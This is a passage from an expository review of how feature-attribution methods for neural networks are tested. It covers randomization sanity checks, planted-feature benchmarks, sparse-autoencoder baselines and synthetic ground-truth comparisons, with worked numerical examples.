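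An average over many models also answers a different question from the attributions of one. The average describes what this kind of training tends to learn, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether perimeter or area is the better predictor of cancer. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs to know about the one model that made the decision, and the other 24 models in the average played no part in it.

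## Randomization tests: which methods ignore the model they explain

When Caraker and colleagues retrained a network from a new random start, its attributions changed. They should have, because they now described a different model. It would be more worrying if a method gave the same attributions after someone replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers, because nobody could find out from those attributions what the model had learned.

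Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. An invariance is a problem only when a person's task depends on the thing that changed. An engineer debugging a network, for example, needs an explanation that depends on the weights, since that is where the bug is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers now call them sanity checks. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so changing the weights always changes the attribution.

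### Destroying the weights or the labels

The weight test starts with a trained image classifier and an attribution method's map for one picture. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and produced the map again. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, continuing to the bottom layer. This took 17 stages on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. In another version, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

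For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 8, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of those labels right. The network could only do this by memorizing the pictures, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared each method's maps for this network with its maps for a network trained on the correct labels. If a method explained a diagnosis from a CT scan the same way when the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, its explanations could not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

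They compared each pair of maps using Spearman's rank correlation, once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests. GradCAM scores coarse regions of a picture using the activity and gradients of the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change in the weight test on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were random. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero when passing backwards through each ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero when its input is negative. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together,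 did not change either. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no model and no training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps from Guided Backpropagation. It also looked like a good explanation, because most people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges. A practitioner who picks the map that best matches her intuition, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did, could easily pick the edge detector's output.

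### Why some formulas lose the model

A test result is more convincing when the formula explains it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, supply the explanation for Guided Backpropagation. Take a small network with random weights and look at one patch y of the picture. Each filter wᵢ fires if it matches the patch well enough that wᵢ·y > 0, and it then affects the output with some weight Vᵢ. The gradient for the patch is

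Σ Vᵢ·wᵢ, summed over the filters that fire

The weights Vᵢ are positive about as often as negative, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the terms with negative Vᵢ. The remaining filters all fire on this patch, so each points partly in the patch's direction. Their other components are random and average out, so the sum resembles the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the whole map approximates the input, whichever class the user asks about. For small colour filters, on the order of a thousand are enough.

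The proof covers only networks with random weights, but Nie and colleagues also tested a trained network, VGG-16. They computed maps for different classes from one photograph of a cat. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for each class, while the gradient map changed greatly.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different flaw in methods that pass only positive credit back through the network, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods can give almost the same explanation for different outputs. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its credit to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the credit starts at the "cat" output, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it starts at the "dog" output, the split after three layers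 is 0.496 to 0.504. The results are so close because every layer mixes the credit further, and there is no negative credit to separate it again.

Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such steps generally converge to a single pattern. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical for a picture where they should have differed. Of the methods they tested that replace the gradient with their own rule, only DeepLIFT avoided this convergence. Its rule lets positive and negative credit influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as the theory predicts.

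The gradient does not have this problem, and neither does the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that equals Gradient×Input on simple networks. It would therefore be a mistake to judge layer-wise relevance propagation as a whole, because only some of its rules lose information about the later layers.

### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, its map of a bird still showed the bird after they had randomized several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

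An earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They objected to the version without signs and argued that the result for Integrated Gradients came from two choices in the analysis.

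One choice was to count pixels that score zero in every network. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about 80% of a typical picture is black and so scores zero against a black baseline. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly took two lists of random positive numbers, set the same half of the entries to zero in both, and got a correlation above 0.8.

Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' scores from nearly 1 to about 0.4. It fell no further because the formula multiplies the averaged slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large scores of one sign or the other even if the slopes are random. Multiplying the same digits by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the picture alone.

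The other choice was to discard the signs of the attributions. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Parts of a handwritten 8 also flipped from positive to negative as the layers became random.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. After randomization on Inception, the maps made without it had about half the structural similarity to their originals that the maps made with it had. On a language model that classified film reviews, both kinds of map changed almost completely. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum, which left little of the input's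 pattern.

Both sides of this dispute accept the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues included the signed correlations in their later paper and still warned that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that the pictures needed more work. The signed scores of Integrated Gradients depend on what the network learned, but a heatmap of their absolute values depends heavily on what the photograph looks like. A user who reads that heatmap as a map of what the network relies on makes a wrong-target error.

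### Whether the task hides the difference

The weight test assumes that a sound method should produce different maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this may be false on MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the picture. A random network can respond to nothing else, and a trained network responds to the digit because it was trained to classify it, so a sound method could return similar maps for both. Many photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception, also show one centred object.

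They designed tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In the hardest task, they pasted two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph always came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five that didn't affect it. The network trained on these pairs reached a test accuracy of about 77%.

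Guided Backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. For the espresso and baboon, its map for a random network covered both photographs, but its map for the trained network covered only the espresso. The gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiments refute the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model, although they rest on example pictures rather than similarity scores over a whole dataset. They don't refute the narrower claim that it ignores which class the user asks about. A network trained on the pairs may learn filters that barely respond to baboons. Guided Backpropagation would then leave the baboon out, even if it lost all the information in the last layers. Yona and Greenfeld did not check whether the map changes when the user asks about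 a different class on the same network. Nie and colleagues had found that it hardly changes in that case.

### Noise passes, and faithful maps can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Many researchers had treated a larger change in the maps as a sign of a better method, even though the easiest way to produce maps that change is to fill them with random numbers.

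Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. For patches A and B from the two maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for two unrelated patches of noise. With variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the factor is below 0.01. So a program that prints fresh random numbers, ignoring both the model and the picture, gets a nearly perfect score. This scoring favours gradient methods, because gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise.

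Their other objection is that random top layers still receive the activity of the trained layers below. If those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. Strong activity also tends to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron through random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

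Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The model had not changed much, so its explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

We can check this argument by treating the alarm function as two layers. The lower layer combines the smoke detectors into s = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, and the top layer computes a·s + b·x₃, with a = 1 and b = 0.3. We then randomize the top layer and draw a = −0.4 and b = 0.9.

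| Method | Original alarm | Random top layer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.9) | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.9) | −1 |

By rank correlation, leave-one-out gets the worst possible score and the Shapley value the best, yet leave-one-out is exactly right about both alarms. With three sensors on, switching off one smoke detector doesn't change s, so it doesn't change the output under any weights in the top layer. Leave-one-out scores badly because it correctly reports something that stayed the same.

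Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation had the worst randomization scores, but they did best at finding regions that affect the network's output. Replacing the regions they chose lowered confidence faster than replacing those chosen by the gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients.

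This is weaker support for Guided Backpropagation than it seems. Blurring changes a patch most where it has sharp edges, which Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight, so an edge detector might do well on the same test without using the network. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is an imperfect standard, since other ways of altering the picture give different results. They recommend keeping the randomization test, but only to decide whether an explanation responds to the weights at all.

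### Attempts at repair

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test so that it could rank methods. One repair averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the comparison, which removes much of the noise that had helped the gradient methods. Those methods then scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of the differences.

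The other repair avoids comparing maps with each other. It measures how disordered a map is before and after someone randomizes the whole network:

score = (ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network)

The disorder ξ is the entropy of the histogram of scores in the map, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. The argument is that a random network's output carries less information, so its explanation should be more disordered. An edge detector scores zero because randomizing the network doesn't change its map. A random number generator should also score about zero, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomization, and this fixes the worst defect of the original test.

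Under the new score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known results. But no method came first in all four combinations of network and dataset, and a few methods sometimes ranked slightly below random attributions. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test and its two repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, with the repaired versions usually scoring higher, though not in every setting.

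It is also unclear why a correct attribution has to become more disordered when the model does. On the alarm, leave-one-out and the Shapley value each give two equal scores and one different score, both before and after the weights change. The entropy stays the same, so both methods get zero on the test, as the edge detector does. Three sensors are an extreme case for a test designed for images, but the assumption behind the test needs an argument in larger cases too.

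Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced at least somewhat different attributions when they randomized the network. All of them, including Guided Backpropagation, therefore pass the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

Researchers still use the test, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity to the model. Several papers from 2026 apply it more carefully than earlier work usually did. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM for the reasons that Binder and colleagues gave. It also reports an unusual case in which, once every layer of a ResNet-50 was random, the output no longer depended on the regions that LIME and KernelSHAP score, and both methods correctly returned blank maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting model, compares attributions from trained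 and random models with each other and with the input data. The comparison with the input directly checks for maps that merely copy it, and both Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did well.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as only one of several diagnostics. Maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the model's last three layers were randomized.

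The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in attribution map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original after full randomization, which looks like a clear failure, but the top 10% of regions in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank their features in opposite orders.

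### Random baselines for learned features

The same logic applies to explanations that don't start from input features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a concept the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked whether the usual scores for these tools would get worse if part of the tool were random.

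They set either the directions or the rule for when each direction is active to random values, froze that part, and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Across the comparisons they summarize, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

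The most impressive of these numbers come from the milder version, which isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some learned direction at right angles to that start. With fully frozen directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. The result for detecting concepts is more troubling, because at one setting fully frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With so many directions to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores, not sparse autoencoders in general. A high score is poor evidence that the trained tool has found the model's own concepts if a partly random tool can also reach it.

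### From test results to the three readings

A failed randomization test is evidence of method error only when the method itself causes the insensitivity. Pixels that are black in every picture, discarded signs, single-object photographs and skip connections can all keep two maps similar even when the method works properly. Guided Backpropagation is still a poor explanation of why a network chose one class over another, because the evidence against it doesn't come only from tests with random weights. Its formula tends to reproduce the picture, and its map hardly changes when the user selects a different class for the same trained network. The versions of relevance propagation that don't distinguish the cat from the spaniel fail for a similar reason.

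These are wrong-target errors. The software computes Guided Backpropagation correctly, but the result doesn't explain what people use it to explain. Someone could defend the method by saying it answers a different question, such as which parts of the picture the network's filters respond to. That may be useful to know, and the espresso experiment suggests that the method can help with it. But it doesn't tell a doctor why the network diagnosed pneumonia and not a collapsed lung.

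The test can't detect most estimation errors. For example, the ten-order estimate of the alarm's Shapley values changes when the weights change, so it passes despite its sampling error.

Failures of this kind also explain little of the conflict Krishna and colleagues measured. None of their six methods modifies the gradient as Guided Backpropagation does, and there are good reasons to think all six respond to the model's weights. Discarding every method that validly fails a randomization test would therefore leave all of those conflicts in place.

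Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model it explains, but warn that this requirement may be too weak to tell methods apart. A method does have to respond in some way to what the model learned, but its ranking of features doesn't have to change a lot, as leave-one-out on the alarm shows. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the requirement because they depend on the weights, yet in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments they did about as well as random guessing at inferring how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

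Passing a randomization test is even less informative about whether two conflicting methods answer different questions or whether no fact decides between them. Take the model with three redundant features, whose Shapley and Banzhaf values were 1/3 and 1/4. If we multiply that part of the model by a random weight c, the scores become c/3 and c/4, so both methods respond in exact proportion to the new weight. We would expect this on either reading. If the methods answer different questions, each average is still a correct summary of the model's outputs. If no fact decides between them, the outputs are still definite, and only the rule for dividing them is indeterminate.

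## Planted-feature tests: which methods miss a known answer

An attribution method can respond to a model's weights, and so pass a randomization test, but still highlight the wrong features. To catch this, experimenters need a model in which they already know which features matter. They usually get one by planting a feature, which means adding something with a known role to the data or the network. Then they check whether the method highlights it. A miss is stronger evidence against the method when they can be more certain that the model uses the planted feature.

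### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted photographs of objects onto photographs of scenes, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. They combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 pictures, each labeled with its object and its scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

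They then checked which part of the picture each network used. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, but raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with gray cut the scene network's accuracy to 9.8%. The object network therefore relies on the objects much more than the scene network does.

Yang and Kim claim to know only this relative importance, not how much the dog matters to either network. They turned it into three scores:

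- The model contrast score is the extra credit that a method gives the object when it explains the object network instead of the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which a method, explaining the scene network, gives the pasted object less credit than the piece of scene it covers.
- The input independence rate uses patches that look like a dog but leave the network's output almost unchanged. It is the share of pictures in which adding such a patch changes the credit for that region by less than 10%.

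GradCAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the last two but badly on model contrast. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly differed between networks, in line with the evidence from randomization tests.

The most alarming result came from the input independence rate. Most methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the dog-like patch much more credit in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim count this as a mistake, but it may not be one. If one pixel in the patch raises the output by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the patch as a whole changes nothing, and Integrated Gradients can correctly give the pixels 2 and −2. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so they would drop the −2 and count the 2 against the method.

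### Making the planted feature necessary

A network may not use a feature even if that feature predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's creators had treated the background as the correct attribution. The network classified well from the background alone, but also from the animal alone.

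Zhou and colleagues therefore first make the other features less useful. Suppose they want a network to rely on a watermark in X-rays. They keep each X-ray's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original X-ray can then reach an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% if r = 0.5. Next they add the watermark to every X-ray whose new label is "cancer" and train the network on the result.

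If the network's expected accuracy on new pictures is higher than max(r, 1 − r), it must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the picture can raise accuracy above that level. With r = 0.5 and 200 test pictures, a network that ignored the watermark would have a probability below 10⁻⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy by luck.

The network can also use the watermark's absence. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify a picture as negative whenever there is no watermark there. An attribution that highlights the empty top edge of a negative picture would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept credit anywhere a planted feature could have appeared.

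High accuracy shows that the network uses the watermark, but it may use other features too. When r = 0.5 and accuracy is nearly perfect, Zhou and colleagues expect almost all the credit to fall on the planted region. They argue that other features can influence the network in at most the few percent of cases it gets wrong. That is true of its decisions, but attribution methods usually explain its scores. Suppose the score is w + 0.8·b, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and b is an irrelevant feature that ranges from −1 to 1. The sign of the score always matches w, so the network is never wrong. But when w and b are both 1, a correct attribution with a baseline of zero gives the watermark only 1/1.8, or 56%, of the credit. Training discourages such a network because b makes its confidence erratic, but high accuracy doesn't rule it out. A method that gives the watermark less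 than 100% of the credit is therefore not always wrong, though one that gives it no credit would be.

### Results for saliency maps

Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on photographs of birds. They trained 100 networks, each on two similar species with random labels and one of five planted changes: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the 70 networks that reached an accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of total credit that fell on the planted region.

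No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence, so they could mislead a user about why the network gave a negative answer. As a network became more accurate during training, SHAP gave the watermark a steadily larger share of the credit. For other methods and other planted changes, the trend was weak or noisy.

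In another experiment, they raised r above 0.5, so that the bird's appearance predicted the label too. They acknowledge that there is then no standard definition of how much credit the planted feature deserves, and they chose the Shapley value. If r = 0.8, a perfect classifier could be right 50% of the time with no features, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the planted feature alone or with both. The planted feature's Shapley value is then at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, or 70%.

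Many saliency maps gave less than the required share, which Zhou and colleagues call concerning. But their calculation divides up the classifier's accuracy on a whole dataset, while a saliency map divides up the classifier's score for one picture, so the two can differ even if the map is correct.

### Attention and rationales

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only these articles now predicted the label. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have been using the articles, but they received 8.6% of the attention. They made up 7.9% of the words, so they got little more attention than other words. Across 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

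The network's design may explain this. The recurrent part mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's representation before the attention layer processes it, so the layer can get information about a "the" by attending to "beer". Attention weights correctly show which positions the layer drew on, but treating them as evidence of which words determined the prediction is a wrong-target error, and in this case a large one.

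Rationale models did better. One part of the model selects some words, and another classifies the review from those words alone. When the model could select between 7% and 15% of the words, it selected articles almost perfectly in all but one setting, where it tended to select the first few words of each review.

Zhou and colleagues then added decoys. They made the articles in one half of each review match the label and changed those in the other half at random, either all to "a" or all to "the". The models still selected almost only articles, but some, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, missed articles that mattered and selected decoys. A rationale model's design prevents unselected words from directly affecting the classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that every selected word affects it.

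### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead made data in which no feature predicts the label. They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. The models did no better than chance, as expected. The researchers then recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences, using ten training runs per model.

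The test relied on the premise that an unbiased method would spread its first choices evenly. The choices were uneven in ways that random noise can't explain. On sequences of periods and commas, the gradient strongly favored the start of the text for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients favored periods.

An even spread isn't a known answer, though, because even a network that has learned nothing useful turns each sequence into a score, and that score may depend more on the first position than on the others. Kamp and colleagues reply that a bias in the model would show up in every method, so when methods disagree about the same model, at least some must be adding their own bias. This doesn't follow if the methods measure different things. For example, the output could have its steepest slope at the first position but change most in total in response to periods.

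### Setting the weights by hand

Any test that trains a network leaves some doubt about what the network learned. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left corner, and the other had a circle in the center and another near the lower right corner. The network classified both pictures correctly. It was also right every time when given only the shapes near the corners, but only half the time when given only the central shapes. An experimenter who expected the central shapes to get the credit would have blamed the attribution method for the network's reliance on the outer shapes.

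Two training pictures are an extreme case, but the same problem can arise in larger benchmarks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) overlays circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that a trained network uses the regions the shapes occupy, but a network could identify a triangle from one corner. Zhou and colleagues' main score for pictures is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds up the credit over the whole planted region, whichever part the network uses.

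Zhang and colleagues remove the doubt by choosing the weights themselves. In their main task, a picture contains patches of four colors on a dark gray background, and the network has to name the color with the most pixels. It recognizes a color by its red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers. To recognize the number 5, for example, it computes

ReLU(I₍>4₎(x) − I₍>5₎(x))

where I₍>4₎(x) is 1 if x is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Inputs of 4, 5 and 6 give 0 − 0, 1 − 0 and 1 − 1, so only 5 produces a 1. A pixel counts towards a color if all three of its values match, and later layers add up the pixels. Zhang and colleagues also made the network respond erratically to colors outside its list, because trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

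They graded each map with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the map credits the relevant pixels), and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background color, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0). The two colors look almost the same to a person, but the network ignores the background color and reacts erratically to black. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the picture into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Its baseline was also black, which may have contributed.

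With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients correctly describes how the output changes between a black picture and the actual one, but it doesn't show which pixels the network counts. This is a wrong-target error. Choosing the right baseline fixes it, but nobody can look up which color a trained network ignores.

In another of their tasks, the network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the right baseline there, and Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were nearly perfect. In the color task, LIME ranked first of eight methods at finding pixels of the winning color, and Integrated Gradients ranked seventh.

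Hand-set weights also let researchers check faithfulness metrics. One common metric inserts pixels into a blank picture in order of their scores and measures how the output changes. When the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colors, this metric's ranking of the methods correlated at only 0.02 with the ranking from the known answer. Without the erratic responses, the correlation was 0.42.

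Even in planted-feature tests, the correct answer depends on which output the method explains. Zhang and colleagues give every pixel of a losing color a true contribution of −1, because more of these pixels would lower the winning color's probability. But these pixels have no effect on the winning color's raw count. Zhang and colleagues say they ran occlusion on the output before it is converted to a probability, where a correct method should give those pixels zero.

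Making the correct answer certain also makes the test less realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and their tests cover only image tasks and two types of network. Failing such a test shows that a method is unreliable on at least one network, but passing is little evidence that it will work on others.

### Comparing a method with its own target

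Some benchmarks compute the quantity that a method is supposed to estimate and measure how close the method gets, rather than testing whether it finds the important features. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) does this for Shapley values whose value function infers absent features from those that are present.

On real data, nobody knows the exact relationship between the features, so the values of absent features can only be inferred approximately. Liu and colleagues instead generate data from distributions they chose. In one, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation ρ. If only x₂ is present, the expected value of x₁ is exactly ρ·x₂.

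Take f = x₁ with ρ = 0.5 and the input (1, 1). The output is 0 with no features present, 1 with x₁ alone, 0.5 with x₂ alone, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.75  and  φ₂ = ½[(0.5 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

A program that aims at these values and returns (0.7, 0.3) has an estimation error. A program that uses independent replacement should return (1, 0), so it would score lower on the benchmark even if it made no estimation error.

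The published results combine these two kinds of difference. On a neural network with ρ = 0.5, Liu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true Shapley values. SHAPR, designed for correlated features, reached 0.930. SHAP, which assumes independent features, reached 0.810, and LIME, which doesn't aim at Shapley values, reached 0.711. SHAPR has the same target as the benchmark, so its shortfall from 1 is a fair measure of estimation error. The shortfalls for SHAP and LIME also include the difference between their targets and the benchmark's.

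The breakDown method had the worst correlation with the Shapley values, −0.127, but the best result on monotonicity, a metric that adds features one at a time in order of their scores. Its monotonicity score was 0.562, only slightly above the 0.525 for random attributions. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown chooses features in a way similar to the metric. Sarpong and Commey point out a more extreme case, in which methods that satisfy completeness automatically pass evaluations that check whether the scores add up to the change in output.

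*ExplainerPFN* (2026) trains a model to predict Shapley values. Its "ground truth" is exact for small sets of features, but for larger sets it is estimated by sampling and so contains some error.

### Newer benchmarks

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) bases the correct answer on interventions on the input, defining a part's true importance as its leave-one-out score.

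The test uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds with removable beaks, wings and other parts. The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing doesn't give the network an unfamiliar picture. The known answer comes from the trained network itself, so the test works even if the network hasn't learned the intended rule and is often wrong.

They adapted the idea to three kinds of data: black-and-white bird silhouettes, time series that record the distance from a central point to each silhouette's outline, and a table with three features. They compared nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. One of their scores, similarity, is 1 for a perfect match.

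| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Table | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

On the silhouettes, the choice of score mattered as much as the choice of method. LIME scored lowest on similarity but highest, at 0.932, on how well a map separates relevant regions from irrelevant ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.510 on separation, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

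The gradient scores almost perfectly on the table because "removing" a feature there means lowering it by one hundredth of its range. The change in output over such a small step is almost exactly the slope times 0.01, so the benchmark computes nearly the same thing as the gradient. For the birds, removing a feature takes away a whole body part. On the same test, the Shapley list for the alarm function would score as mostly wrong, because its similarity to the leave-one-out list is 0.23 when both are scaled to sum to 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accurately measure how far each method is from a removal effect, but a low score is an error only if the user wanted to know that effect.

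In May, Katakam (2026) published a benchmark for tabular data in *AGOP-IxG*. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and only five or six of the features affect the labels. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. Katakam compared four common methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient to emphasize directions that matter across the whole training set. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the planted answer.

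| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

AGOP-IxG leads throughout this table, but it did not lead in every comparison. LIME was better at picking out the top features in the linear task (precision 0.915 against 0.895), but came last in the other two tasks. On two real datasets, Katakam replaced each method's top features with their average values, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The five methods performed almost equally, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

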